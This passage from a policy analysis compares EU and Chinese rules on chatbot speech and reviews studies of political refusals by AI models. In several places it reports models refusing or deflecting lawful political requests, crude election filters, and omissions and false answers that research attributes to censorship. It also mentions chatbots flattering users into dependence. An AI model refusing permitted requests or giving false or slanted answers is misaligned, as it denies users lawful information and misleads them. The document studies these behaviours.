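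In the immigration chatbot example, the red line would roughly mean that the Commission could not ask OpenAI to stop the chatbot from arguing for lower immigration. If the sentence calling an ethnic group criminal by nature breaks a national hate speech law, the Commission could ask what OpenAI does to prevent such sentences. If the chatbot also gives a false but lawful crime statistic, the Commission could ask for better sourcing in general or a warning that answers may contain errors.

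The line is not entirely clear, though. Labels and fact-checks are permitted, but a fact-checker has to decide whether a claim is false, which is not content-neutral in any ordinary sense. Husovec acknowledges that even fact-checking restricts somebody's expression to some degree. The Commission's election guidelines also fit his theory badly, because in them the Commission asks companies to reduce the reach of AI-generated misinformation without limiting this to illegal content. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission may not have formally crossed the line, but companies can still learn from them what content their regulator wants to see less of.

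The line binds only the Commission. A company may ban any lawful content in its terms and conditions, within limits that the Act sets. This protects the company's freedom to run its own service, but it also means that an official who can't order a company to remove an opinion might get it removed by hinting that it should be.

### Who decides what a risk is?

Rachel Griffin, another legal scholar, makes a more basic objection: "risk" is the wrong word for much of what Article 34 covers. Estimating probability and severity only makes sense if people agree on what counts as harm. People who disagree about nuclear power can at least agree that a meltdown would be bad. They have no comparable agreement about what good civic discourse is, so no one can measure damage to it neutrally.

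Griffin doesn't deny that platforms cause harm, but argues that deciding which harms to call risks, how to measure them and what to do about them depends on the values and interests of whoever decides. On protecting children, for example, a feminist might worry about posts that promote narrow ideals of beauty, and a homophobic politician about posts that tell teenagers that gay people exist. Article 34 mentions minors but doesn't specify which of these concerns counts as a risk. Similarly, if a filter removes a lot of political disinformation along with some independent political news, data alone can't settle whether the filter was a good idea.

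Campaign groups have noticed that the wording is open to interpretation. Liberties, a network of European civil liberties organisations, worked with the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) on a paper that interprets the clause on civic discourse and elections. A nationalist party would probably interpret the clause differently.

Griffin expects the interpretations of large companies and state institutions to prevail in practice. Companies have an incentive to adjust filters because this costs less than changing a business model that rewards attention-grabbing content. Governments that want more control over political speech may also like filters. Companies and governments can therefore agree to treat risk as a matter of bad posts by users. Griffin also worries about the Commission's preference for dialogue with companies and voluntary commitments, since officials can use these to influence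 speech without a public decision that anyone could contest.

Niklas Eder instead concludes from the law's vagueness that public bodies should not set the substantive standards for these risks. That would keep the state from deciding what healthy public debate looks like, but companies may well end up setting the standards themselves, which is the outcome Griffin describes as corporate capture.

All three address a slightly different question from whether the Act is a value mandate. Griffin is right that applying Article 34 requires value judgements, but that alone doesn't make it a value mandate in the strong sense. It would be one only if officials used it against dissent from a doctrine, which Husovec's red line forbids.

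### What the subpoenaed documents show

The House Judiciary Committee says officials have been doing this for years. The committee, which has a Republican majority, subpoenaed ten technology companies and received thousands of internal documents and messages between the companies and the Commission. It concludes that the Commission has run a decade-long campaign to censor the internet. The documents are more useful than the conclusion, because the committee often infers pressure when a company changed a rule some time after the Commission asked about it.

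Several documents show that "voluntary" commitments were hard to refuse. In June 2023, when Google employees discussed whether to join a new group on generative AI under the disinformation code, one wrote that they didn't "really have a choice". According to Meta's internal notes from March 2024, the head of the Commission's enforcement unit, Prabhat Agarwal, told companies that they would need "equal or better" alternatives if they departed from the election guidelines. Another senior official, Renate Nikolay, said that the Commission could consider a refusal to join the code when judging whether a company complied with the Act. The Google and Meta documents are fairly credible because the companies wrote them for their own use, before the subpoenas.

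The best evidence of pressure against opinions, as distinct from pressure to join a code, comes from the EU Internet Forum, which the Commission's home affairs department set up in 2015 to counter terrorist use of the internet. The forum is separate from the Digital Services Act. By 2023 it had published a handbook on "borderline" content, defined as content that is not illegal but may be harmful and that extremists may exploit. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the handbook's categories include "populist rhetoric", "anti-EU" content, "anti-elite" content and "political satire". After a 2022 workshop, Commission staff told participants that borderline content called for measures such as making it less visible and cutting off its advertising income.

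Many of these categories are viewpoints. The committee's list includes opposition to the EU but not enthusiasm for it. A related study described the idea that European countries should tighten their asylum laws as borderline anti-immigrant rhetoric, and by that standard the chatbot's housing argument might be borderline too. The handbook is about violent extremism, though, and it may list satire because extremists use jokes to spread their ideas. It is hard to tell, because the committee mostly quotes the names of the categories. The handbook isn't binding either, but according to the committee, the election guidelines refer companies to the forum's documents for best practices, which links those documents more closely to the Act.

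The Slovak election of September 2023 was the first national election in the EU after the Act became enforceable. In its internal guide for moderators, TikTok listed "There are only two genders" and "Children cannot be trans" as examples of hate speech, while noting that such claims were common in Slovak politics. These are political opinions, and a platform that removes them before an election takes a side in the debate. But the committee's account of the election includes no request from the Commission about these statements, and TikTok's global rules already treated misgendering as hate speech before the Act applied.

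Four days before the vote, the Commission itself sent TikTok a list of at least 63 "problematic" accounts, which the Slovak interior ministry seems to have compiled. According to the list's notes, one account focused on domestic politics and "most probably complies" with TikTok's rules. Another account's listed fault was that it supported the Communist Party of Slovakia. TikTok banned 19 of the accounts and found few or no violations in 16. The committee concedes that some of the content was objectionable, and it doesn't say whether any of the accounts it describes as political were banned.

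So TikTok could refuse, at least some of the time. Even so, this is probably the committee's strongest example. A regulator that could fine the company sent it a list of named accounts, with comments on their politics, in the week of an election. If the Commission had ordered TikTok to remove the lawful accounts, it would have crossed Husovec's red line. Sending the list without an order may have been legal, but that would understandably not reassure the owner of a listed account.

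A second direct intervention came in late 2022, after the Act had passed but before it applied. After fact-checkers complained about an American documentary on vaccines, the Commission asked platforms to look into it and reply in writing. YouTube replied that it had removed the film for violating its policies.

The committee also found that TikTok changed its worldwide rules because of the Act. An internal document lists compliance as the "primary motivation" for changes that took effect in 2024. The new rules covered "media presented out of context" and kept "marginalizing speech", including some coded statements, out of the app's main feed. The committee calls this censorship of true information, which is partly fair, although a genuine video of a riot can mislead people if the caption gives the wrong country. The document shows that TikTok had the Act in mind, but not that the Act or the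 Commission required these particular rules.

Other parts of the report are weaker. The committee writes as if Article 34 lists disinformation as a systemic risk, but the word comes from the preamble. It also presents the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, as punishment for defending free speech. But the grounds it describes for the fine are the misleading use of blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data, neither of which involves removing an opinion.

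### The Commission's answer and the independent evidence

The charge, as Euronews summarised it, is that the Commission unfairly targets conservative and populist views and tries to manipulate elections. The Commission rejects accusations of censorship. Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, said in 2022 that she did not want a Ministry of Truth and that the Commission's actions did not focus on assessing content. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, told the committee in August 2024 that the Act is neutral about content and applies only in the EU.

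Breton was poorly placed to make it. Earlier that month, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, he had sent Musk a letter warning that the Commission would "make full use" of its toolbox if the interview had harmful effects in Europe. The Commission said he had acted without approval, and he resigned in September. The letter is a good example of a threat against lawful political speech, and the Commission's reaction suggests that his colleagues saw the problem.

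Independent assessments have mostly found the Act too weak. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviews elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and calls the picture of the Act's effectiveness "sobering". Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examines the risk reports that large platforms published in November 2025 and finds no substantive progress in how they deal with civic discourse and elections.

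The Romanian case also shows how uncertain the facts can be when officials have to act. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services alleged that Russia had covertly supported the winner through TikTok. The House Judiciary Committee reports that TikTok told the Commission it had found no evidence of the 25,000-account network at the centre of the allegation. TikTok had an interest in saying so, but the Commission could not assume that the intelligence services were right.

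These findings make the committee's account of total control over online speech hard to believe. They don't refute its individual examples, because a law can fail to protect elections and still lead companies to remove lawful posts. Griffin's analysis would predict both, since removing posts is cheaper for companies than redesigning a platform.

The Act does work differently in practice than on paper, though the difference is smaller than the committee claims. Its text restricts some content to protect listed values, and it gives the Commission no power to ban a lawful opinion. In practice, officials have sometimes singled out lawful political content for attention, and companies had reasons to go along. None of the documents shows the Commission requiring anyone to affirm a doctrine. But a handbook that classes "anti-EU" content as borderline comes close to disfavouring dissent from a doctrine,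 and it would be a viewpoint rule if it were binding.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns social media, where users can notice that a post has disappeared. If the Commission asks OpenAI in 2027 how ChatGPT handles "anti-migrant" content, and OpenAI responds by training ChatGPT not to make the housing argument, users will not be notified, and OpenAI will have no formal decision to challenge in the EU courts.

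## What do China's core socialist values require of a model's outputs?

Unlike either of the European laws, China's Interim Measures require a company to uphold a named set of official values. An engineer can't tell from twelve abstract words which answers to block, so Chinese regulators have turned the words into lists of banned content, and the lists into test questions. What the values require of a chatbot depends largely on how regulators wrote those lists and questions.

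### The twelve values

Hu Jintao, then the Communist Party's general secretary, presented the values in his report to the Party's national congress in November 2012. The Party sorts them into three levels:

- for the country: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
- for the individual: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

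In 2018 China's legislature added a sentence to the constitution under which the state advocates these values.

Democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law also appear in the EU's founding treaty, but the Party means something else by them. Under what it calls "whole-process people's democracy", citizens vote for local congresses and officials consult the public, but no party may compete with the Communist Party for power. Equality includes equality before the law and between ethnic groups, but not an equal chance to found a party and win office. The constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but another article forbids citizens to use their freedoms against the interests of the state or society.

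In Party usage, the rule of law means that the Party governs through laws and leads the courts that apply them. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then China's chief justice, told judges to resist judicial independence and the separation of powers, which he considered mistaken Western ideas. A 2013 internal Party directive, usually called Document No. 9, warned officials about people who promote "Western constitutional democracy" and "universal values".

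A chatbot that praises democracy can still get its provider into trouble if it adds, for example, that a democracy needs at least two parties that can win.

### Article 4, clause by clause

Article 4 of the Interim Measures opens with a general duty to obey the law and respect social mores, ethics and morality, followed by five clauses.

The first clause contains the command to uphold the core socialist values and a list of content that other laws already prohibit. Some of these prohibitions, such as those on promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would be familiar in Europe. The clause also covers violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". The rest protects the state and its political system. Providers may not let a model produce content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, incites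 separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability.

Chinese courts have read "inciting subversion" to cover more than calls for violence. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for this crime, citing several essays and a manifesto, Charter 08, that called for peaceful change to a multi-party system. Similar text from a chatbot would presumably count as inciting subversion too.

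The second clause requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, and build and run the model. The grounds it lists are race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health. This is close to the European concern with bias but broader in one respect, because it covers every public generative AI service, while the AI Act's duty to examine data for bias applies only to high-risk systems.

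The third clause deals with intellectual property, trade secrets and unfair competition. The fourth protects other people's physical and mental health, image, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information. The fifth calls for effective measures to make services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable. A European lawyer would find little to object to in the text of these three clauses.

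If a Chinese company offered the chatbot that argues for fewer immigrants, the sentence calling an ethnic group criminal by nature would breach the first two clauses. The housing argument and the conclusion would probably be allowed, because nothing in Article 4 protects a particular immigration policy. But if the chatbot also blamed the housing shortage on one-party rule, it would have a problem under the first clause that it would not have in Europe.

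Critics think the apolitical clauses also serve political ends. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) call the system "censorship by design". Article 7 requires providers to improve the truth, accuracy and objectivity of their training data. Citing the legal scholar Ge Chen, they argue that this requirement, combined with the political rules, means excluding whatever data the Party considers sensitive. The text of Article 7 doesn't require this reading, but it does little to rule it out. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama also point out that Chinese officials and courts interpret terms like "social morality" broadly.

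### From values to test questions

Two documents make the duty testable. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) is an English translation of the first, which a committee on cybersecurity standards published in February 2024. The second is the national standard that replaced it in November 2025, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China. Both sort 31 risks into five classes:

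| Class | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violating the core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the national image, ethnic hatred, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
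| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medical or financial services | 20 |

In testing, the drafters treated an output as violating the core socialist values if it contains any of the kinds of content banned in the first class. The eight entries in that class are nearly the same as the list in the first clause of Article 4, and the last covers anything else that laws or regulations prohibit. The drafters did not write a test for whether an answer is patriotic, friendly or harmonious.

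The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand. They check another sample of at least 1,000 with keywords or with classification models, which automatically sort text into categories. The model must reach the 90 percent pass rate in each check. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each risk in the first class, and the provider updates it weekly.

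The 90 percent threshold is more lenient than it sounds because it applies to all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 400 about the first class, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could give a forbidden answer to half of those and still pass, if it made no other mistakes. Passing wouldn't make those answers legal under the Interim Measures.

In a separate test of refusals, testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse, which cover the first two classes of risk, and at most 5 percent of the others.

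The bank of questions that the model should answer has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't comply by training its chatbot to avoid Chinese politics altogether. If a user asks how the National People's Congress works, the chatbot is supposed to answer without harming the nation's image. A dry description would pass, and so would praise, which is probably safer than a description that mentions how rarely the congress votes anything down.

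Since 2021, insulting or defaming China's official heroes and martyrs has been a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The model should answer questions about these people, but a sceptical answer could repeat a claim that a person might be jailed for making.

Both documents also require providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". These are the same for the boiling point of water, but "mainstream perception" of the causes of the famine of 1959 to 1961 might mean what most historians think or what Chinese textbooks teach, and the standard doesn't specify which.

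### Filing before launch

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the filing procedure as a licensing requirement, because companies must complete it before they launch.

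Under the 2024 document, the company assesses itself or hires an outside agency. For each provision, it records whether the service conforms, does not conform, or is not covered. If the company does the assessment itself, at least three people in charge sign the report, including its legal representative. The company submits the report when it files. It may report only partial compliance if it explains why and what it plans to do. Later, under Article 19, officials can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from and how people labelled it.

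Outsiders know much less about what officials do with the reports. The Diplomat's *Aligning AI With China's Authoritarian Value System* notes that little is known about how the safety assessment works in practice. For example, it would matter a great deal whether officials ask their own questions and whether they would accept a model that failed half of the political questions.

The national standard, GB/T 45654, is formally voluntary, like the European code of practice. The "T" marks it as recommended. But its introduction connects it to filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to follow it. The organisations that drafted it include Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

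The newer standard is looser in some ways. The 2024 document required companies building on someone else's model to use one filed with the authorities, and it banned training on information that China blocks online. Neither rule appears among the 2025 requirements. The limits on refusals remain, but in an appendix "for reference". CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

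### Companions and deepfakes

Like the Interim Measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) apply the core socialist values to AI. They regulate deepfakes and other synthetic media, and one of their stated purposes is to promote the values. According to The Diplomat, the rules also require services to adhere to the correct political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation.

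The newest extension covers chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. Five government departments published rules for them in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they also offer such interaction.

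Article 8 forbids these services to generate content that violates the core socialist values. It also prohibits content that the Interim Measures do not list, such as illegal religious activity, stirring up antagonism between groups, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its legitimacy. An AI girlfriend might fall under the last of these if it told a user that the official history of the Cultural Revolution leaves out too much. Article 11 requires the training data to conform to the values as well.

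But most of the rules have nothing to do with ideology. They ban excessive flattery that makes users dependent, psychological manipulation, and virtual partners for minors. If a user is about to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The service must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When the draft appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw it as a significant step beyond controlling content and towards addressing a broader range of social harms.

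Providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator when they launch such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials can suspend the service and fine the provider up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if people's lives or health are harmed. A large company would lose far more from a suspension than from these fines.

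### The official case

The purposes of the Interim Measures, under Article 1, are to promote the healthy development and regulated use of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the lawful rights and interests of citizens and organisations. Article 3 commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security, and to "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials described the companion rules in almost the same words.

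Chinese officials treat protecting the political system and protecting the user as parts of one task. They treat the core socialist values as part of the public interest, much as a European official might treat democracy, and not as one side of a debate on which the state might have stayed neutral.

Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University who does not speak for the government, offers a fuller defence. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compares the draft companion rules with laws in New York and California. In her account, the American laws assume that AI is a value-neutral tool and that users are rational individuals who can look after themselves, so the state steps in only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft assumes that users are vulnerable and belong to a network of relationships, so it requires companies to build values into the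 design.

This argument is reasonable when applied to chatbots that flatter lonely people into dependence, and many Western critics of the industry would agree with it, but it supports the political clauses less well. A user who can't tell simulated affection from real affection may need protection from the company, but it is hard to see how a ban on historical nihilism provides it.

### How strict is the regime?

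Several scholars find the rules more lenient towards industry than they look. The final text of the Interim Measures, from July 2023, is less strict than the first draft from April. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that regulators dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan, exempted organisations that don't offer AI to the public, and replaced several absolute goals with a duty to take effective measures. The Japanese legal scholar Fujio Kawashima describes the change as a sharp turn from control towards innovation (川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*).

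Zhang goes further, arguing that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state wants AI to grow. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. A weak economy and American limits on chip exports have made it even less willing to regulate strictly. She worries that this leniency could lead to accidents. Her paper predates both the national standard and the companion rules, which include user protections she found missing.

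But a regime can be lenient about business and strict about politics, and Zhang's own evidence suggests that China's is. She thinks fear of losing control over public discourse has been the main reason for China's early AI rules. In 2018 the authorities had the popular news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores, then required its owner, ByteDance, to align the app's recommendations with socialist values. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. Zhang explains the leniency towards harms like job losses and discrimination partly by the fact that they don't yet threaten political stability, a reason that wouldn't cover an answer calling for a second political party.

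### Which clauses require affirmation?

Most of the operative rules are prohibitions. The list in Article 4, the 31 risks and Article 8 of the companion rules describe content that a model may not produce. The main exception is the command to "uphold" the values, and in the standards it is mostly a heading for the bans. The deepfake rules, which call for a "correct" orientation, come closer to requiring affirmation of the values.

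Regulators have removed more demanding wording at least three times. The 2023 draft required AI-generated content itself to "embody" the values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023), while the final text requires the provision and use of a service to uphold them. The 2024 testing document required providers to screen user input to guide the model towards "positive" content, but the 2025 standard does not. The draft companion rules called for training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture", as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted, but the final version leaves this out. The regulators may have concluded that nobody can test for such things, or that companies would struggle to comply.

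People who test models may still expect outputs to affirm these values. The Diplomat describes a comparison by the Chinese company Equal Ocean in which an early version of ChatGPT scored very badly on safety, partly because it could not "provide correct guidance based on socialist core values". A model could avoid all banned content and still fail to provide such guidance. Equal Ocean is a private company and its test has no legal force, but a developer preparing to file has reason to prefer a model that also passes tests like this one.

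The first clause of Article 4 forbids dissent from a doctrine, which makes it a value mandate in the strong sense even without a requirement to affirm that doctrine. The Chinese chatbot may argue for fewer immigrants without mentioning socialism. If its user asks whether an opposition party should be allowed to campaign on immigration, it can decline to answer, describe the present system or defend it, but it can't argue that the party should be allowed to campaign.

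## Do models answer differently under the two kinds of law?

Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and some also get the facts wrong more often when they do answer. Studies of the mostly American chatbots that Europeans use have found nothing similar, although some of these chatbots refuse questions about elections. It is much harder to tell how far the law causes any of this, because models from different countries also differ in their training data, their makers' policies and the languages they handle best.

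### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that were censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and (except for Baidu's Ernie Bot) in English. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable".

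When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models, though two of the Chinese models did no worse than OpenAI's. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned author of Charter 08, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. A false answer like this may be worse for the user than a refusal, because someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt it. But models also produce false details about people who appear little in their training data, so not every such error is censorship.

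To check whether the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious in general, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 questions on topics that people in China can discuss fairly openly. On these, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made much less difference than the country the model came from.

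Safety training is another possible explanation, since a model that avoids spreading propaganda may avoid political claims altogether. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with influence operations, includes 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5, an American model, was more willing to help with them (83 percent) than with harmless political claims in general (70 percent). The paper concludes that political censorship partly explains two Chinese developers' low scores.

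### The same request in different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed an experiment that says more about what the Chinese models are avoiding. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, covering 18 topics such as pension reform and rules for online speech. Each topic came in several versions, which differed in three ways:

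- whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to research or write something alone;
- whether the user supported or opposed the government's policy;
- whether the request was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place.

The settings differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In one example, Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

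The table shows how often the models explicitly refused these requests in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A model that was only cautious about politics would not behave this way. Chinese models also don't seem to refuse political requests in general more often than American models do. When Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help with a coup, with harmful non-political ones, the Chinese models seemed more averse to the political requests. But randomly dividing the same eight models into two groups would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

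More surprisingly, the Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government's policy, compared with 24 percent of requests to express support alone. Protecting a doctrine would not explain refusing to help its supporters organise. The result does fit Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which singles out services with a "capacity for social mobilization". The government seems to worry about people organising for any cause, and the models' refusals are consistent with that concern.

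The Chinese models still refused 42 percent of requests that only expressed opposition, 18 percentage points more than for requests that expressed support. This is probably the clearest measurement of viewpoint discrimination in any of these studies. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests, most could tell criticism from organising, so the refusals don't come from confusing the two.

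Counting only refusals can also miss many evasive answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models deflected 23 percent of the political requests, for example by recommending official channels or hedging heavily, compared with 2 percent in English. The gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was also about 42 points smaller in Chinese, and counting deflections as refusals did not fully restore it.

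### What models leave out

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) covers omissions as well as refusals. The researchers asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and analysed 156,486 answers. They called it "soft censorship" when a model left out something that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned, such as an accusation of war crimes against a politician.

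DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out, so a study that counted only refusals would have made it look quite open.

The omission results are unreliable, though. Most of the models were Western, so the consensus was largely Western too, and a model whose answers differed from it might look censored. The consensus on crimes covered only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born people. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers, which would leave more out even without censorship.

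Western models refused too. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, had the highest refusal rate among them, followed by the French model Mistral. Gemini refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. American law does not require these refusals, so Google's own policy is the likelier cause.

Models from the same country can also differ in slant. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares the moral judgements in models' descriptions of political figures. It finds differences between regions. It also finds that American models differ from one another, especially over progressive values, and that Chinese models aimed at domestic users differ from those aimed at international users. Companies evidently have some room to shape a model's politics under the same national law.

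### Models that Europeans use

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave eight models 64 prompts each on lawful but contested subjects. The prompts asked for arguments or Facebook posts on questions such as whether systemic racism exists in the United States or whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or argued against what the user had asked for.

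| Model | Country | Prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | United States | 100% |
| Llama 4 | United States | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 91% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | China | 53% |

The only European company in the test had one of the most open models. Claude answered fewer prompts than DeepSeek, but it refused only prompts that asked for Facebook posts. Like every other Western model, it answered all the prompts that asked for arguments. Only DeepSeek and Qwen refused to give arguments, always on topics that are sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen or the treatment of the Uyghurs.

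The American models had also become more willing to answer. Between February 2024 and September 2025, the share of prompts answered rose from 36 to 73 percent for Anthropic's models, from 46 to 91 percent for Google's and from 71 to 80 percent for OpenAI's. The AI Act entered into force during that time, and its systemic-risk duties began to apply weeks before the second test. The Act had evidently not made these models more reluctant overall, although the Commission could not yet enforce those duties. The second test was also small, though larger than the one in 2024, and was in English only.

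Elections are the main exception. In 2024, Microsoft and Google added filters that made their chatbots refuse questions about elections. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of three chatbots in ten languages that swapped "EU election" for "US election" in otherwise identical prompts. According to AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*, Gemini blocked 98 percent of the election prompts and Microsoft's Copilot about half, while ChatGPT's website had no additional election filter. Copilot blocked 90 percent of English prompts about the EU elections but only 28 percent of German ones.

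This pattern fits the Digital Services Act to some extent. Google and Microsoft ran search engines subject to the Act's heaviest duties, and OpenAI did not. AI Forensics reports that the two companies added the filters after outside investigations and a request for information from the Commission. But the investigations had also embarrassed the companies, for instance by showing that Copilot made factual errors in 30 percent of its answers to simple election questions. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* credits the group's own research with improving Copilot's safeguards in German. A company worried about bad press might have added the filters without any law.

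Whatever caused them, the filters were crude rather than partisan. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* reports that in June 2024 Gemini refused every question about how the European Parliament elections worked. A voter who couldn't find out how to register was worse off whichever party she supported. In free-speech law terms, the filters were content-based but did not obviously favour a viewpoint.

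Some chatbots' answers lean politically. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that gave several models a Danish newspaper's candidate quiz and found that they tended to favour certain parties at or left of the centre. The slant isn't uniform, however. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave Gemini beliefs that matched those of Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, and Gemini explicitly recommended voting for it. Fidesz is one of the EU's best-known critics, so European law had at least not stopped Gemini from recommending such a party.

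### Ranking the laws and testing models against them

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also ranked six jurisdictions by how well their laws and policies on generative AI protect free expression. The United States scored 93.8 percent, the EU 91.3, Brazil 85.8, South Korea 70.0, India 58.5 and China 12.0. The researchers criticised the EU's broad hate speech rules and poorly defined "systemic risk" provisions, but still scored it much closer to the United States than to China.

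The ranking comes from an organisation that campaigns for free speech and has no obvious reason to favour the EU. But it measures laws against international human rights standards, which the EU's Charter largely shares and Chinese officials interpret very differently. The ranking therefore shows that European law restricts expression much less than Chinese law by a liberal standard, but not that the standard is neutral.

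One benchmark tests models against European and Chinese law together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, used 13 laws and regulations, including the AI Act and the Interim Measures, to write 4,435 questions about bias, fairness, privacy and values. They gave 24 models points for spotting the legal risk in a scenario and for leaving out prohibited content. GPT 5.5 scored 79 out of 100, Qwen 3.7-Max 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33. The French model Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 32.

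The main results combine the two legal systems, so they don't show whether a model that does well on European law does badly on Chinese law. The scores also seem to reflect general ability more than obedience to any government. OpenAI's two GPT models scored higher than every Chinese model even on the questions about values, and OpenAI probably didn't train them to uphold the core socialist values.

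### Law, company or training data?

Training data is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Decades of censorship have removed many facts and opinions from the Chinese internet, so a model that learns from Chinese text may be ignorant or biased even if nobody trains it to refuse anything.

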